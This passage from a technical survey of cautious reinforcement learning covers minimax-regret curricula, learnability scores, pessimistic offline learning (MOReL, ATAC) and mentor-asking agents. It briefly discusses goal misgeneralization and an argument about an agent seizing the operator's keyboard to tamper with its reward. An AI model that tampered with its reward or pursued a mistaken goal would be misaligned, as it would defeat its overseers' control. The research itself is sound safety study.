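2. List the environments that the adversary still chooses, and freeze the agent's behaviour after every history that can occur in them.
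3. Remove these environments from the adversary's options and find an equilibrium on the rest. The agent may change its behaviour only after other histories.
4. Repeat the freezing and solving until the adversary has chosen every environment at some point.

In the example, the first round produces the coin toss. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them in the next round without changing what it does in T-mazes.

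Beukman and colleagues prove that the policy still minimizes the largest regret after every round. Its regret in the environments from earlier rounds stays the same, and its largest regret in the remaining ones does not rise. This is because the agent can always keep its previous policy, so its best response in a new round cannot be worse than that policy.

The final policy may still do worse in the remaining environments than a policy designed for them alone. Suppose an ordinary maze starts with the same view as a T-maze but always has its goal on the right. The agent must still choose left or right at random at that turn, and it can adapt only after it sees something that no T-maze contains. The proof also assumes that every round reaches an equilibrium, which may never happen in training, and there could be as many rounds as environments.

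A simpler and less strict method than freezing behaviour would be to minimize regret afresh after each observation, over all the environments that are still possible. Beukman and colleagues give an example in which this wastes good evidence. An agent receives a signal about whether it is in environment A or B, which is correct 99% of the time, and must then bet $100 on one of them. Betting on the signal wins $98 on average, $2 less than an agent with full knowledge would win. But both environments are still possible after the signal, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200 in either. An agent that starts afresh at that point ignores the signal and tosses a coin, much as an agent following the worst-case rule ignored the forecast in version 2, and its regret over the whole game is $100.

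### A siren before the disaster

The payoff table shows what the refinement can and cannot repair. Suppose a siren sometimes sounds before the agent acts. The siren means that either a flood or a fire is coming, and the agent has to run to a hill or a lake. The hill is worth 20 in a flood and 0 in a fire, and the lake is the reverse. The agent's best option is to toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 10 in either disaster. Without a siren, the agent faces version 1 of the table.

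Party has a regret of 7 in Ordinary, which is less than 10, so the largest regret is 10 whether the agent would choose Steady, Build or Party on a day without a siren. Because the three tie, the agent is paralyzed again, even though it knows on such days that neither a flood nor a fire is coming.

The refinement fixes this by freezing the coin toss after a siren and then minimizing regret over Ordinary and Doomed alone, so the agent picks Build. In version 2, the agent picks Build with probability 7/8, as it would if there were no floods or fires.

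Without a siren to separate the cases, the refinement cannot help, because every scenario begins with the same history and later rounds have nothing to change. The agent would have to choose among all five acts at once. If the hill and the lake earn nothing in Ordinary or Doomed, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 10, which requires tossing a coin between the hill and the lake. The agent would then never build anything, even if floods and fires were one-in-a-million events.

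The refinement can also leave a tie unbroken. Suppose the agent can pick up a lamp at the start of a T-maze. The lamp makes no difference in the two original mazes, but a third maze that looks the same gives a reward of 0.5 to an agent with the lamp and nothing to one without it. The largest regret is 1.0 either way, so the first round may freeze a policy that leaves the lamp behind. An agent that applied leximin to its regrets would pick up the lamp. So would one that used best-effort tie-breaking, because leaving the lamp behind is dominated. Beukman and colleagues suggest moving towards leximin as future work.

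### Levers, blindfolds and robots

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is a practical approximation of this procedure. It keeps several lists of high-regret levels and moves to a new list after a fixed amount of training. It rejects any new level that the agent cannot distinguish from one on an earlier list. A single policy learns throughout, but only from the parts of each attempt that differ from the earlier levels.

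In the simplest test, the agent sees one of three signals and chooses between two actions. Each signal could come from either of two environments that need opposite actions, so regret can't fall below 1.0 for one signal and 0.175 for each of the others. Ordinary regret training reached the 1.0 minimum but left regret for the other two signals above theirs, while ReMiDi reached the minimum for all three. When each environment had its own signal, ordinary regret training removed all the regret.

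The lever game has 64 levers, one of which is correct. Pulling it gives a reward of 1, and pulling any other gives −1. The adversary can hide the answer, which makes the reward or penalty ten times as large. An agent that guesses then loses about 9.7 on average when it could have earned 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, even an agent that is always wrong has a regret of only 2. Regret training therefore used almost only games with hidden answers, and the resulting agent acted at random even when it could see the answer. Both this agent's policy and that of the agent trained with ReMiDi minimize the largest regret, but the ReMiDi agent was always right when the answer was visible and guessed equally well when it was hidden.

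In another test, the adversary could blindfold an agent in a maze. Under regret training, it did so almost all the time, and the agent learned less than with ReMiDi. The regret-trained agent still solved many of the test mazes, so training on irreducible regret is not always useless.

The robot experiments had two kinds of level. In one, the robot had to walk while the program distorted its motor commands. In the other, it had to guess the correct sign of one command, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table shows the trained robots' average reward for walking without distortion, over ten runs per method.

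| Robot | Regret training | Worst-case training | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Regret training and worst-case training both spent most of their time on the guessing levels, which is unsurprising because so much reward depended on a guess. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the settings to have high irreducible regret and that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest this is because a single policy can do well on every level of some benchmarks, and because the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate for the adversary to keep finding irreducible regret. If inaccurate estimates do help prevent stagnation, it could become more common as the estimates improve.

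ReMiDi also requires information about which histories each environment can produce. A program can calculate this in a deterministic simulator but would probably have to learn it elsewhere.

### Scoring levels by how often the agent succeeds

Another response is to choose levels by learnability, p(1 − p), instead of regret. Rutherford and colleagues, who used learnability to check estimates of regret, also trained agents on levels chosen this way. They interpret the success rate p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. Their program tests the agent on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It trains the agent for 50 updates on an equal mix of these and new random levels, then repeats the selection.

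Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels to test the agents and looked at the ones each agent handled worst. In the single-robot navigation task, all the methods had similar average success, but training on learnability gave better results on the worst levels. Selecting levels by exact regret also worked well, but only when the program excluded unsolvable levels in advance. They calculated this regret as 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, so an unsolvable level always has the maximum regret of 1.

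The table compares the two scores on the earlier examples, using true regret.

| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed maze | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| T-maze, coin toss | 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary maze, solved half the time | 50% | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Hidden lever, random guess | 1.6% | 19.7 | 0.015 |
| Visible lever, random guess | 1.6% | 2.0 | 0.015 |
| Visible lever, right half the time | 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

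Learnability should work well in the lever game. Levels with hidden and visible answers have the same score at first, but once the agent starts using the visible answers, those levels score higher and the agent practices them more. In the T-maze, however, the agent can only guess, and being right half the time by luck earns the highest possible score, just as a half-learned skill would. The harm is smaller than with regret, because ordinary mazes that the agent solves half the time score just as high, so they stay in training.

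Mead and colleagues point out that measuring success rates takes many attempts. An agent that solves a level 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, which would give the level a score of 0.

The formula also applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails. Monette and colleagues extend it to other rewards using the spread of the agent's returns on a level. They found that this spread could be large on levels where the agent did very badly, so they also favour levels whose average return is close to the overall average. Their convergence proof covers regret but not learnability, because it requires the adversary to gain exactly what the agent loses. In their experiments, exact regret produced the most robust agents in mazes, while learnability did best in a harder family of grid tasks.

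*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses learnability to select levels, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* uses it to monitor training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) discusses learnability as a way to judge problems that language models generate for their own training, but notes that it does not measure novelty or variety.

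*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proposes selecting levels by novelty as well as regret, so that training also includes levels with less regret but more to teach. This could bring ordinary mazes back into training, but it would not necessarily remove the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues gave each T-maze a different random border, so every one could get a high novelty score if the score were based on appearance.

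### Regret and mistaken aims

Irreducible regret also weakens a safety argument for regret training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, like a mouse that runs to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and is worth at most 1. Always running to the corner then lowers the mouse's average reward by at most 0.01, so training that stops just short of the best average may leave the mouse with this behavior. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be close to 1, so an adversary that maximizes regret can increase it by choosing such mazes.

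If the agent can see which environment it is in, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible average, however often each environment occurs in use. If the agent cannot see this, the guarantee is weaker. For a mixture Λ of environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues split a policy's average regret into two parts:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \Lambda) = \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \Lambda) - V(\pi, \Lambda)}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\min_{\pi'} \text{Regret}(\pi', \Lambda)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

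In an equal mixture of the two T-mazes, tossing a coin earns 0 on average, and no policy earns more. The reducible part of the regret is therefore 0, and the irreducible part is 1.0.

The guaranteed margin then grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest worst-case regret any agent can achieve minus the irreducible regret of the mixture that the agent meets in use. If the agent meets only ordinary mazes, and one policy could solve them all perfectly, g is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. These mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so an agent that gets no reward still satisfies the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like that of Beukman and colleagues as a remedy.

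The experiments avoid this problem because the agent sees the whole maze. In one task the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, the agent needs keys to open chests and may learn to collect more keys than it can use. The share of training mazes that could expose the wrong aim ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

With random training, agents learned the wrong goal unless this share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, 1% was enough for every regret-based method. The most successful method made small edits to high-regret mazes and calculated regret from the true best return. It performed well in all three tasks, even at the smallest share.

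The same method did worse than random training in the key task when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own attempts. The mazes that showed the agent had the wrong aim contained few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by chance. As a result, the estimates missed much of the regret that training could have removed.

Further tests left out the revealing mazes altogether. Regret training could still correct the mouse's goal, but only if the program's edits could create such mazes, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward also has to be right in those rare mazes. If the mouse were rewarded for reaching an empty corner, it would have no regret in those mazes, and the adversary would have no reason to choose them.

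## Learning from fixed data with pessimism

Adversarial training needs a simulator that can keep producing new mazes and new failures. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that nobody has an accurate simulator of the people involved in medicine, education or online recommendation. Trial and error on real patients can also do serious harm. Offline reinforcement learning avoids both problems by learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, such as a hospital's past treatment decisions, without further trials.

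The records show only what followed the actions that people or earlier programs took. Most offline learners therefore assume the worst about actions that are missing from the data or rare in it. This usually helps, but it causes trouble if every policy soon leads to situations the data doesn't cover.

### Why missing data calls for caution

Suppose a hospital has used one treatment 1,000 times, with a 60% success rate, and has tried 20 others once each. Each of the others has a true success rate of 40%. At least one of them almost certainly succeeded on its only trial, so a learner that ranks treatments by their average result will choose one with a 100% success rate from a single trial. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation.

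Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty Γ(s,a) from the estimated value of each action a in state s. The penalty must be at least as large as the likely error in the estimate. A common penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the records. With a penalty of exactly 1/√n, the familiar treatment scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57, and a treatment that succeeded in its only recorded use scores 1 − 1 = 0.

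If the penalties are large enough, the learner never overestimates a policy, and it underestimates one by at most twice the penalties along that policy's path. The learned policy π̂ has the highest estimate, so it can fall short of the best policy π* only by as much as the learner underestimates π*:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Gamma(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

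where H is the number of steps. The bound depends only on how well the data cover what the best policy does. If that policy takes 5 steps and each appears 10,000 times in the records, the loss is at most 0.1, however rare the bad actions are. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner does almost as well as any policy that the data cover well. This requires what Jiang and Xie call single-policy coverage, which is much easier to get than all-policy coverage, where the data must include everything that any policy might do.

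The records also don't have to contain the policy's whole course of action. Jiang and Xie give the example of a single state with two actions and a recorded agent that chose between them at random. Over 30 steps, only about one recording in a billion would show the first action every time. A method that compares complete recordings would need an enormous amount of data to evaluate the policy "always take the first action", but a method that uses the state needs only enough examples of each action.

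### A state with no way out

The bound is useless if the data cover no good policy. MOReL (Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning), which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020, shows what can happen then. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it the canonical method of its kind. It has three steps:

1. Train several models of the environment on the records.
2. Classify an action in a given state as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold.
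3. Plan in a model where every unknown action leads to a halting state, which has a large negative reward and no exit.

The halting state resembles the fail state researchers use to handle support shift, but here the agent enters it because of gaps in the data. If halting is at least as bad as anything that could actually happen, a policy's value in this model is roughly a lower bound on its real value.

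Suppose that the acts in the payoff table take time and that the records cover only the first 5 steps. Steady yields half a point per step for 12 steps, Build yields 10 points at step 12, and Party yields 3 points at once. After step 5, every policy reaches the halting state, so the penalty is the same for all of them and does not affect the choice. Before the penalty, Steady earns 2.5 points, Build earns 0 and Party earns 3. The learner picks Party because the records are short, even though nothing in them suggests a disaster.

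The threshold in the second step can cause a similar failure. In a published NeurIPS 2020 review of MOReL, a reviewer noted that the strictest setting would classify every action as unknown, and that MOReL "would not work properly" in that case. Every action would lead straight to the halting state, so the actions would differ only in their immediate rewards, as in the contamination model with R = 1. The reviewer also thought it would be more natural to increase the penalty with an action's uncertainty than to treat all unknown actions alike.

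### When halting looks attractive

The effect of a halting state depends on whether ordinary steps bring rewards or costs. Suppose an unknown action immediately ends the episode with a one-off penalty, and the discount factor is 0.95.

If each recorded step earns 1, continuing forever is worth 20, so the agent has a strong reason to stay close to the recorded behaviour. An alternative that earns 1.5 per step but leaves the data after 5 steps is worth only 6.8, even before the penalty. The agent rejects the alternative, although it might have kept earning 1.5 per step, for a total of 30.

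If each step instead carries a penalty of 1, going on forever adds up to a penalty of 20. An agent with no goal to reach then does best to end the episode at once if the halting penalty is below 20. If it has a goal, the choice depends on the distance. With a halting penalty of 10, the agent walks to a goal 10 steps away, for a total penalty of 8.0, but gives up on one 30 steps away, where the total would be 15.7. When it gives up, it deliberately takes an action with unknown consequences because its designers made the penalty for the unknown smaller than the penalty for carrying on. The agent in Lava World made the same kind of choice when it jumped into the lava.

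Some methods don't use a large penalty. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, ends the episode in a state worth 0. That is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. But if every step has a negative reward, 0 is the best value available, and a designer would have to shift the rewards or add a penalty.

A very large penalty prevents the agent from seeking out the halting state, but it also makes the agent prioritize staying within the data over earning reward. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance of leaving the data means an average loss of 10, which is half the value of earning 1 per step forever.

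### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed how little the reward can matter. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, and in many runs they replaced the recorded rewards with zero at every step, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with the sign reversed.

Many of these agents still behaved well. One task was to make the Hopper robot move forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policies that had produced the data, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer.

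Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Pessimism gives the agent an incentive, which they call a survival instinct, to stay within the data in the long run. In the Hopper data, a recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best walking. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore learns to walk, regardless of how walking is rewarded.

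They illustrate this with a small grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic method learned the same successful policy with all three wrong rewards. An agent that imitated the data failed because many recorded actions led towards the lava or left the agent to run out of time.

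When training on wrong rewards, Li, Misra and colleagues removed the final transitions from the recordings of Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, so the learner had no examples of a fall as a normal end to an episode. This matters for the halting problem because walking forward brings mostly negative rewards when the reward signs are reversed. If the data had shown that falling ends the episode with no further negative rewards, the agent might well have learned to fall over.

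The survival instinct was much less useful when the data did not favour good behaviour:

- All the recordings of HalfCheetah, a robot that cannot end an episode by falling, last 1,000 steps. In most cases, agents trained on wrong rewards did no better there than the recorded policies.
- Some Hopper and Walker2D data came from many different policies, which gave the agent several ways to stay within the data, good and bad. Agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse there than agents trained on the true reward.
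- When an expert had produced all the data, staying within it meant acting like the expert. All five algorithms then reached expert level on Walker2D and HalfCheetah, even with wrong rewards.

More varied data can therefore make the agent worse if the reward is wrong, although variety usually helps an agent with the right reward. The choice of algorithm also mattered. CQL, a popular method, almost always failed on Walker2D when the rewards were wrong.

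The results also cast doubt on benchmark scores, because an agent may score well thanks to its data without learning much from its reward. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a check. They estimate how much the data help by

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negative}})}$$

where J* is the best achievable score and the other terms are the scores after training on each kind of wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst is 0, the estimate is 1, which means the data do nothing to make up for a wrong reward.

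Designers could use the survival instinct for safety. In a preliminary test, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted all the unsafe steps from a set of recordings and trained ordinary offline learners on the rest. The learners performed about as well as the best specialized safety methods, except on one group of tasks. But the same instinct can preserve a harmful pattern, such as a social bias in past decisions, and the researchers warn that changing the rewards may not easily correct it.

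### Measuring improvement over a baseline

The pessimism described so far is absolute, because it looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. Relative pessimism looks for the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline policy μ, usually the one that produced the data:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M \in U}\;\bigl[V(\pi,M) - V(\mu,M)\bigr]$$

The baseline scores 0 in every model in the uncertainty set, so the best achievable worst-case score is at least 0. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline in all of these models, including the true one if the set contains it. A loss that affects all policies equally cancels out, as it does with regret. But relative pessimism compares policies with the same baseline in every model, whereas regret uses the best policy for each model.

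Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm called ATAC. It does not need a list of models. Let Q^π(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A standard result gives the improvement over the baseline as

$$V(\pi) - V(\mu) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr]$$

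where s and a come from the records and Q^π(s,π) is the average value of the actions that π would choose in s. If the new policy's actions are worth 0.1 more than the recorded ones on average, and γ is 0.95, the total improvement is 2.

Nobody knows Q^π, so ATAC trains a second network, the critic, to supply an estimate f. The critic's training minimizes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\bigr]}_{\text{apparent improvement}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2\bigr]}_{\text{conflict with the data}}$$

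The second term, shown here in simplified form, is small when the value of each recorded action matches the reward r that followed plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The critic is therefore trained to rate the policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions, with a penalty for contradicting the records. The policy network, called the actor, learns more slowly and is trained to increase the critic's estimate of its improvement over the recorded actions. A small β weakens the penalty on the critic, which makes the learner more pessimistic.

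### A guarantee that survives bad tuning

With enough data, ATAC's policy is at least as good as the baseline for every β of 0 or more. The true Q^π agrees with the data, so its conflict term is 0 and its total equals the true improvement, apart from a constant factor. The critic minimizes the total, so its total is no higher than that. Because the conflict term is never negative, the apparent improvement can't exceed the true one either. The actor can always get an apparent improvement of 0 by copying the baseline, so the policy it chooses has an apparent improvement of at least 0, and therefore a true improvement of at least 0.

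The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values and that the actor can represent the baseline. With N recorded steps, the possible shortfall includes a term proportional to β/N, which shrinks as the data grow if β grows more slowly than N. ATAC also comes close to the best policy that the data cover well, but only if β is about right. Cheng and colleagues use a β proportional to N^(2/3). The error then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

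ATAC differs most clearly from absolute pessimism when β is 0 and the critic can ignore the rewards. ATAC then imitates the baseline, since any other policy might be worse. Under absolute pessimism, the critic can give every policy a value of 0, so they all tie, as in version 1 of the payoff table. Cheng and colleagues call these solutions "degenerate". They suggest starting ATAC at β = 0 and increasing it until performance drops, which should never require trying a policy much worse than the baseline.

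### Benchmark results

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 datasets from D4RL, a widely used benchmark for offline learning. They also built an otherwise identical version with absolute pessimism. The table shows median scores over ten runs on some of the datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | ATAC (relative) | Absolute version |
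|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Walker2D, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Opening a door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Handling a pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |

ATAC scored higher than the absolute version on 17 of the 24 datasets and lower on five. The absolute version sometimes did much worse than the behaviour it had learned from, even though Cheng and colleagues chose β for each method and dataset by testing the trained policies. On one Hopper dataset, ATAC improved on the recorded behaviour for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only for a narrow range of values.

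ATAC also outperformed most earlier methods, but it did badly on HalfCheetah data from a random policy, where it scored 3.9 and the best other method scored 38.8. Cheng and colleagues think it learned too slowly on that data.

On the pen task, ATAC and every other method tested did far worse than the people who had provided the data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the people's actions depended on what had happened earlier, whereas the actor sees only the current state. If so, the guarantee that ATAC never does worse than the baseline doesn't apply, because it holds only when the actor can do what the baseline does.

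### When the baseline's own reward is uncertain

*MAHALO* (Li, Boots and Cheng, 2023) extends ATAC to data where some rewards or actions are missing. For example, an agent may have videos of an expert without the expert's commands, or long recordings, only a few of which include rewards. MAHALO trains a reward function along with the critic, choosing both to make the policy's estimated performance as low as the data allow.

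Li, Boots and Cheng also built a version with absolute pessimism. It has no guarantee of improving on the baseline, and they found it more sensitive to its settings. Its one theoretical advantage is that the learner needs to know only the new policy's rewards to estimate that policy's value. Estimating an improvement also requires the baseline's rewards, so gaps in what the learner knows about those can cause errors too.

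Li, Boots and Cheng compared the two versions on three robots with five kinds of incomplete data. The absolute version scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons on Hopper and Walker2D, mostly by small margins. On HalfCheetah it scored lower in all five, averaging 34 to the relative version's 57. They suspect a weakness in the underlying absolute method, which had also done worse than ATAC on HalfCheetah in the earlier tests. The survival instinct may also contribute, since it helps most with robots that can fall.

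### The choice of baseline in the payoff table

For the payoff table, the baseline is Steady, since it means carrying on as before. In version 2, Party is 3 points worse than Steady in Ordinary and 1 point better in Doomed, so it scores −3. Build is 4 points better in Ordinary and equal in Doomed, so it scores 0, the same as Steady. The table shows the scores with each act as the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of Steady | Score of Build | Score of Party | Choice |
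|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | −3 | Steady or Build |
| Build | −4 | 0 | −7 | Build |
| Party | −1 | −1 | 0 | Party |

With Steady as the baseline, the agent no longer picks Party, but it has no reason to prefer Build to Steady. The scores are the same in version 1. If Ordinary were the only scenario, Build would score 4 and the agent would choose it. Adding a scenario where Build and Steady do equally well reduces Build's score to 0. Relative pessimism therefore violates Maskin's condition, which minimax regret satisfies.

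Build dominates Steady, so breaking ties in favour of undominated policies would solve this case. But tie-breaking would not help if Steady had a tiny advantage in Doomed. If Steady scored 0.01 there in version 1, Build would score −0.01 and the agent would stay with Steady, giving up 4 points in Ordinary to avoid losing 0.01 in Doomed. The planner who rejected lopinavir–ritonavir because it might be slightly worse than standard care reasoned in the same way.

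Randomizing breaks the tie in version 2, but brings back some of the recklessness. Choosing Build and Party with equal probability beats Steady by 0.5 in both scenarios, and no other mixture guarantees a larger gain. The agent then averages 6.5 in Ordinary, where Build alone would give 10. If Party scored only 0.01 in Doomed, the agent would choose Party even more often, about 57% of the time. It would still do no worse than Steady in either scenario, but it would keep almost none of Build's advantage over Steady in Ordinary.

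The last row of the table shows the limits of this protection. If the recorded agent always chose Party, a learner that uses that agent as its baseline also chooses Party, because every alternative is 1 point worse in Doomed.

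## General learning agents: asking a mentor, and weighing worst cases by a prior

ATAC compares a new policy with recorded behaviour, so it needs records that cover the task. An agent in an unfamiliar world may have no such records, may never see the same situation twice, and may make mistakes it cannot undo. One way to make such an agent cautious is to let it hand difficult decisions to a mentor. Another is to group the possible environments into hypotheses, assume the worst only within each hypothesis, and weigh the results by a prior, which is the probability the agent gives each hypothesis before it has any evidence.

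### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that starts with a huge list of world-models, such as every environment a computer program could simulate. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after every step. A model's predictions can depend on the entire history, so the world doesn't have to be an MDP with a manageable number of states. Cohen and Hutter scale rewards so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

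At each step, the agent keeps models in order of their current probability, starting with the most probable, until their total exceeds a chosen share β. If five models have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 12%, 5% and 3% and β is 0.9, it keeps the first three, which add up to 92%. It then finds the policy with the best worst case over these models. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it keeps more models, which may lower a policy's worst case.

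An agent like this would avoid almost anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. Calculate Y, the best worst-case value that any policy has over the retained models.
2. Draw one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculate X, the value of that policy in that model.
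3. Draw a random positive number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
4. Ask the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is exactly 0.

The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better. If X exceeds Y by 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 25% probability.

### When a retained model predicts no reward whatever happens

If one of the retained models predicts zero reward from now on, whatever the agent does, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, as in version 1 of the payoff table. But Y is also 0, so the agent asks the mentor instead of picking an act arbitrarily. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition.

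The repair works only when the value the agent can guarantee is exactly zero. Suppose the payoffs in the table are divided by 10, and the agent gives Doomed a probability of 10% and knows that the mentor would choose Build. With β at 0.95, it retains both scenarios. In version 1, it always asks the mentor. In version 2, Party guarantees 0.1, so the zero condition doesn't apply. The agent draws Ordinary 90% of the time, which makes X equal to 1. It then asks the mentor only if Z is below 0.9, which happens 45% of the time. Overall, it asks about 40% of the time and chooses Party the other 60%.

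With β at 0.85, Ordinary alone covers enough of the probability, so the agent drops Doomed and chooses Build without asking. As with any uncertainty set, the probability of Doomed affects only whether the agent retains it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the zero condition arises only finitely often, assuming that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. As the agent learns, the retained models' predictions about its own behaviour approach the truth, so the pessimistic value eventually stays above 0. The assumption about rewards excludes a real disaster that reduces all later rewards to zero, although the agent's models can still predict one.

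### Avoiding what has never happened before

In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's from the same point onwards, and the probability that the agent asks for help falls towards 0. The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

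The main safety result is that, for any event E that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, although the mentor might. The designers need only a list of models rich enough to include programs that detect E. They do not have to describe E or even recognize it themselves.

The proof pairs the true environment with a twin that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E has not happened, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the twin less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to retain the twin, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers a plan with a positive worst case or, if none exists, asks the mentor. The probability that this protection ever fails is at most

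$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability. If that is one in a million, the designers need a β of 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter respond that a period of mentor-led steps beforehand could make the true model much more probable. It would make the twin more probable in the same proportion, but the ratio between them would not change. If the twin started out a thousand times less probable than the truth, its probability could never exceed about 0.1%, and β would still have to be at least 0.99999.

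Pessimism is useful here because the agent can avoid causing E. Suppose instead that E is the clock reaching midnight, which happens whatever the agent does. At midnight, every plan has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent asks the mentor. In the hours before, the worst case includes only rewards that arrive by midnight, so unless the agent happens to ask for help, it would choose a small reward at 11 pm over a large one at 1 am. Getting past midnight refutes the twin in which rewards stop then, but another twin has them stop the following night. The probabilities of all these twins add up to no more than 1, so the twins for later nights must eventually become too improbable for the agent to retain. Until then, the agent behaves like a planner in the contamination model that has little future to plan for.

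Cohen and Hutter prove what happens in the limit, but they give no bound on how many steps the agent needs. They also have no practical algorithm for a large list of models.

One objection is that a program could imitate the mentor instead, which would also be fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter reply that a pessimistic agent can exploit patterns the mentor misses. Roughly, a 99% pessimistic agent should act on any pattern that is more than 99% likely to be real, given what it has observed, and they think people overlook such patterns very often. This is plausible, but the coin example is the only case where they prove that the agent does better.

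Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose an operator scores the agent by typing numbers on a keyboard, and the agent has two models of its reward. Seizing the keyboard yields a high reward if reward is whatever number somebody types, but a low one if reward is the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent that retains both models gives that experiment a low value. They add that a reassuring argument like this one needs more rigour than a worrying one.

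### Permanent mistakes

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only learn what an action does by trying it, and a single try is irreversible.

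Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Some of it compares the agent with a better policy only from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell is successful, since all its remaining actions are equally good. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantees in this group, which compare the agent with the mentor from the same history, even if the mentor's own actions would never have led there.

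Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards over T steps. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. Their guarantee depends on several assumptions:

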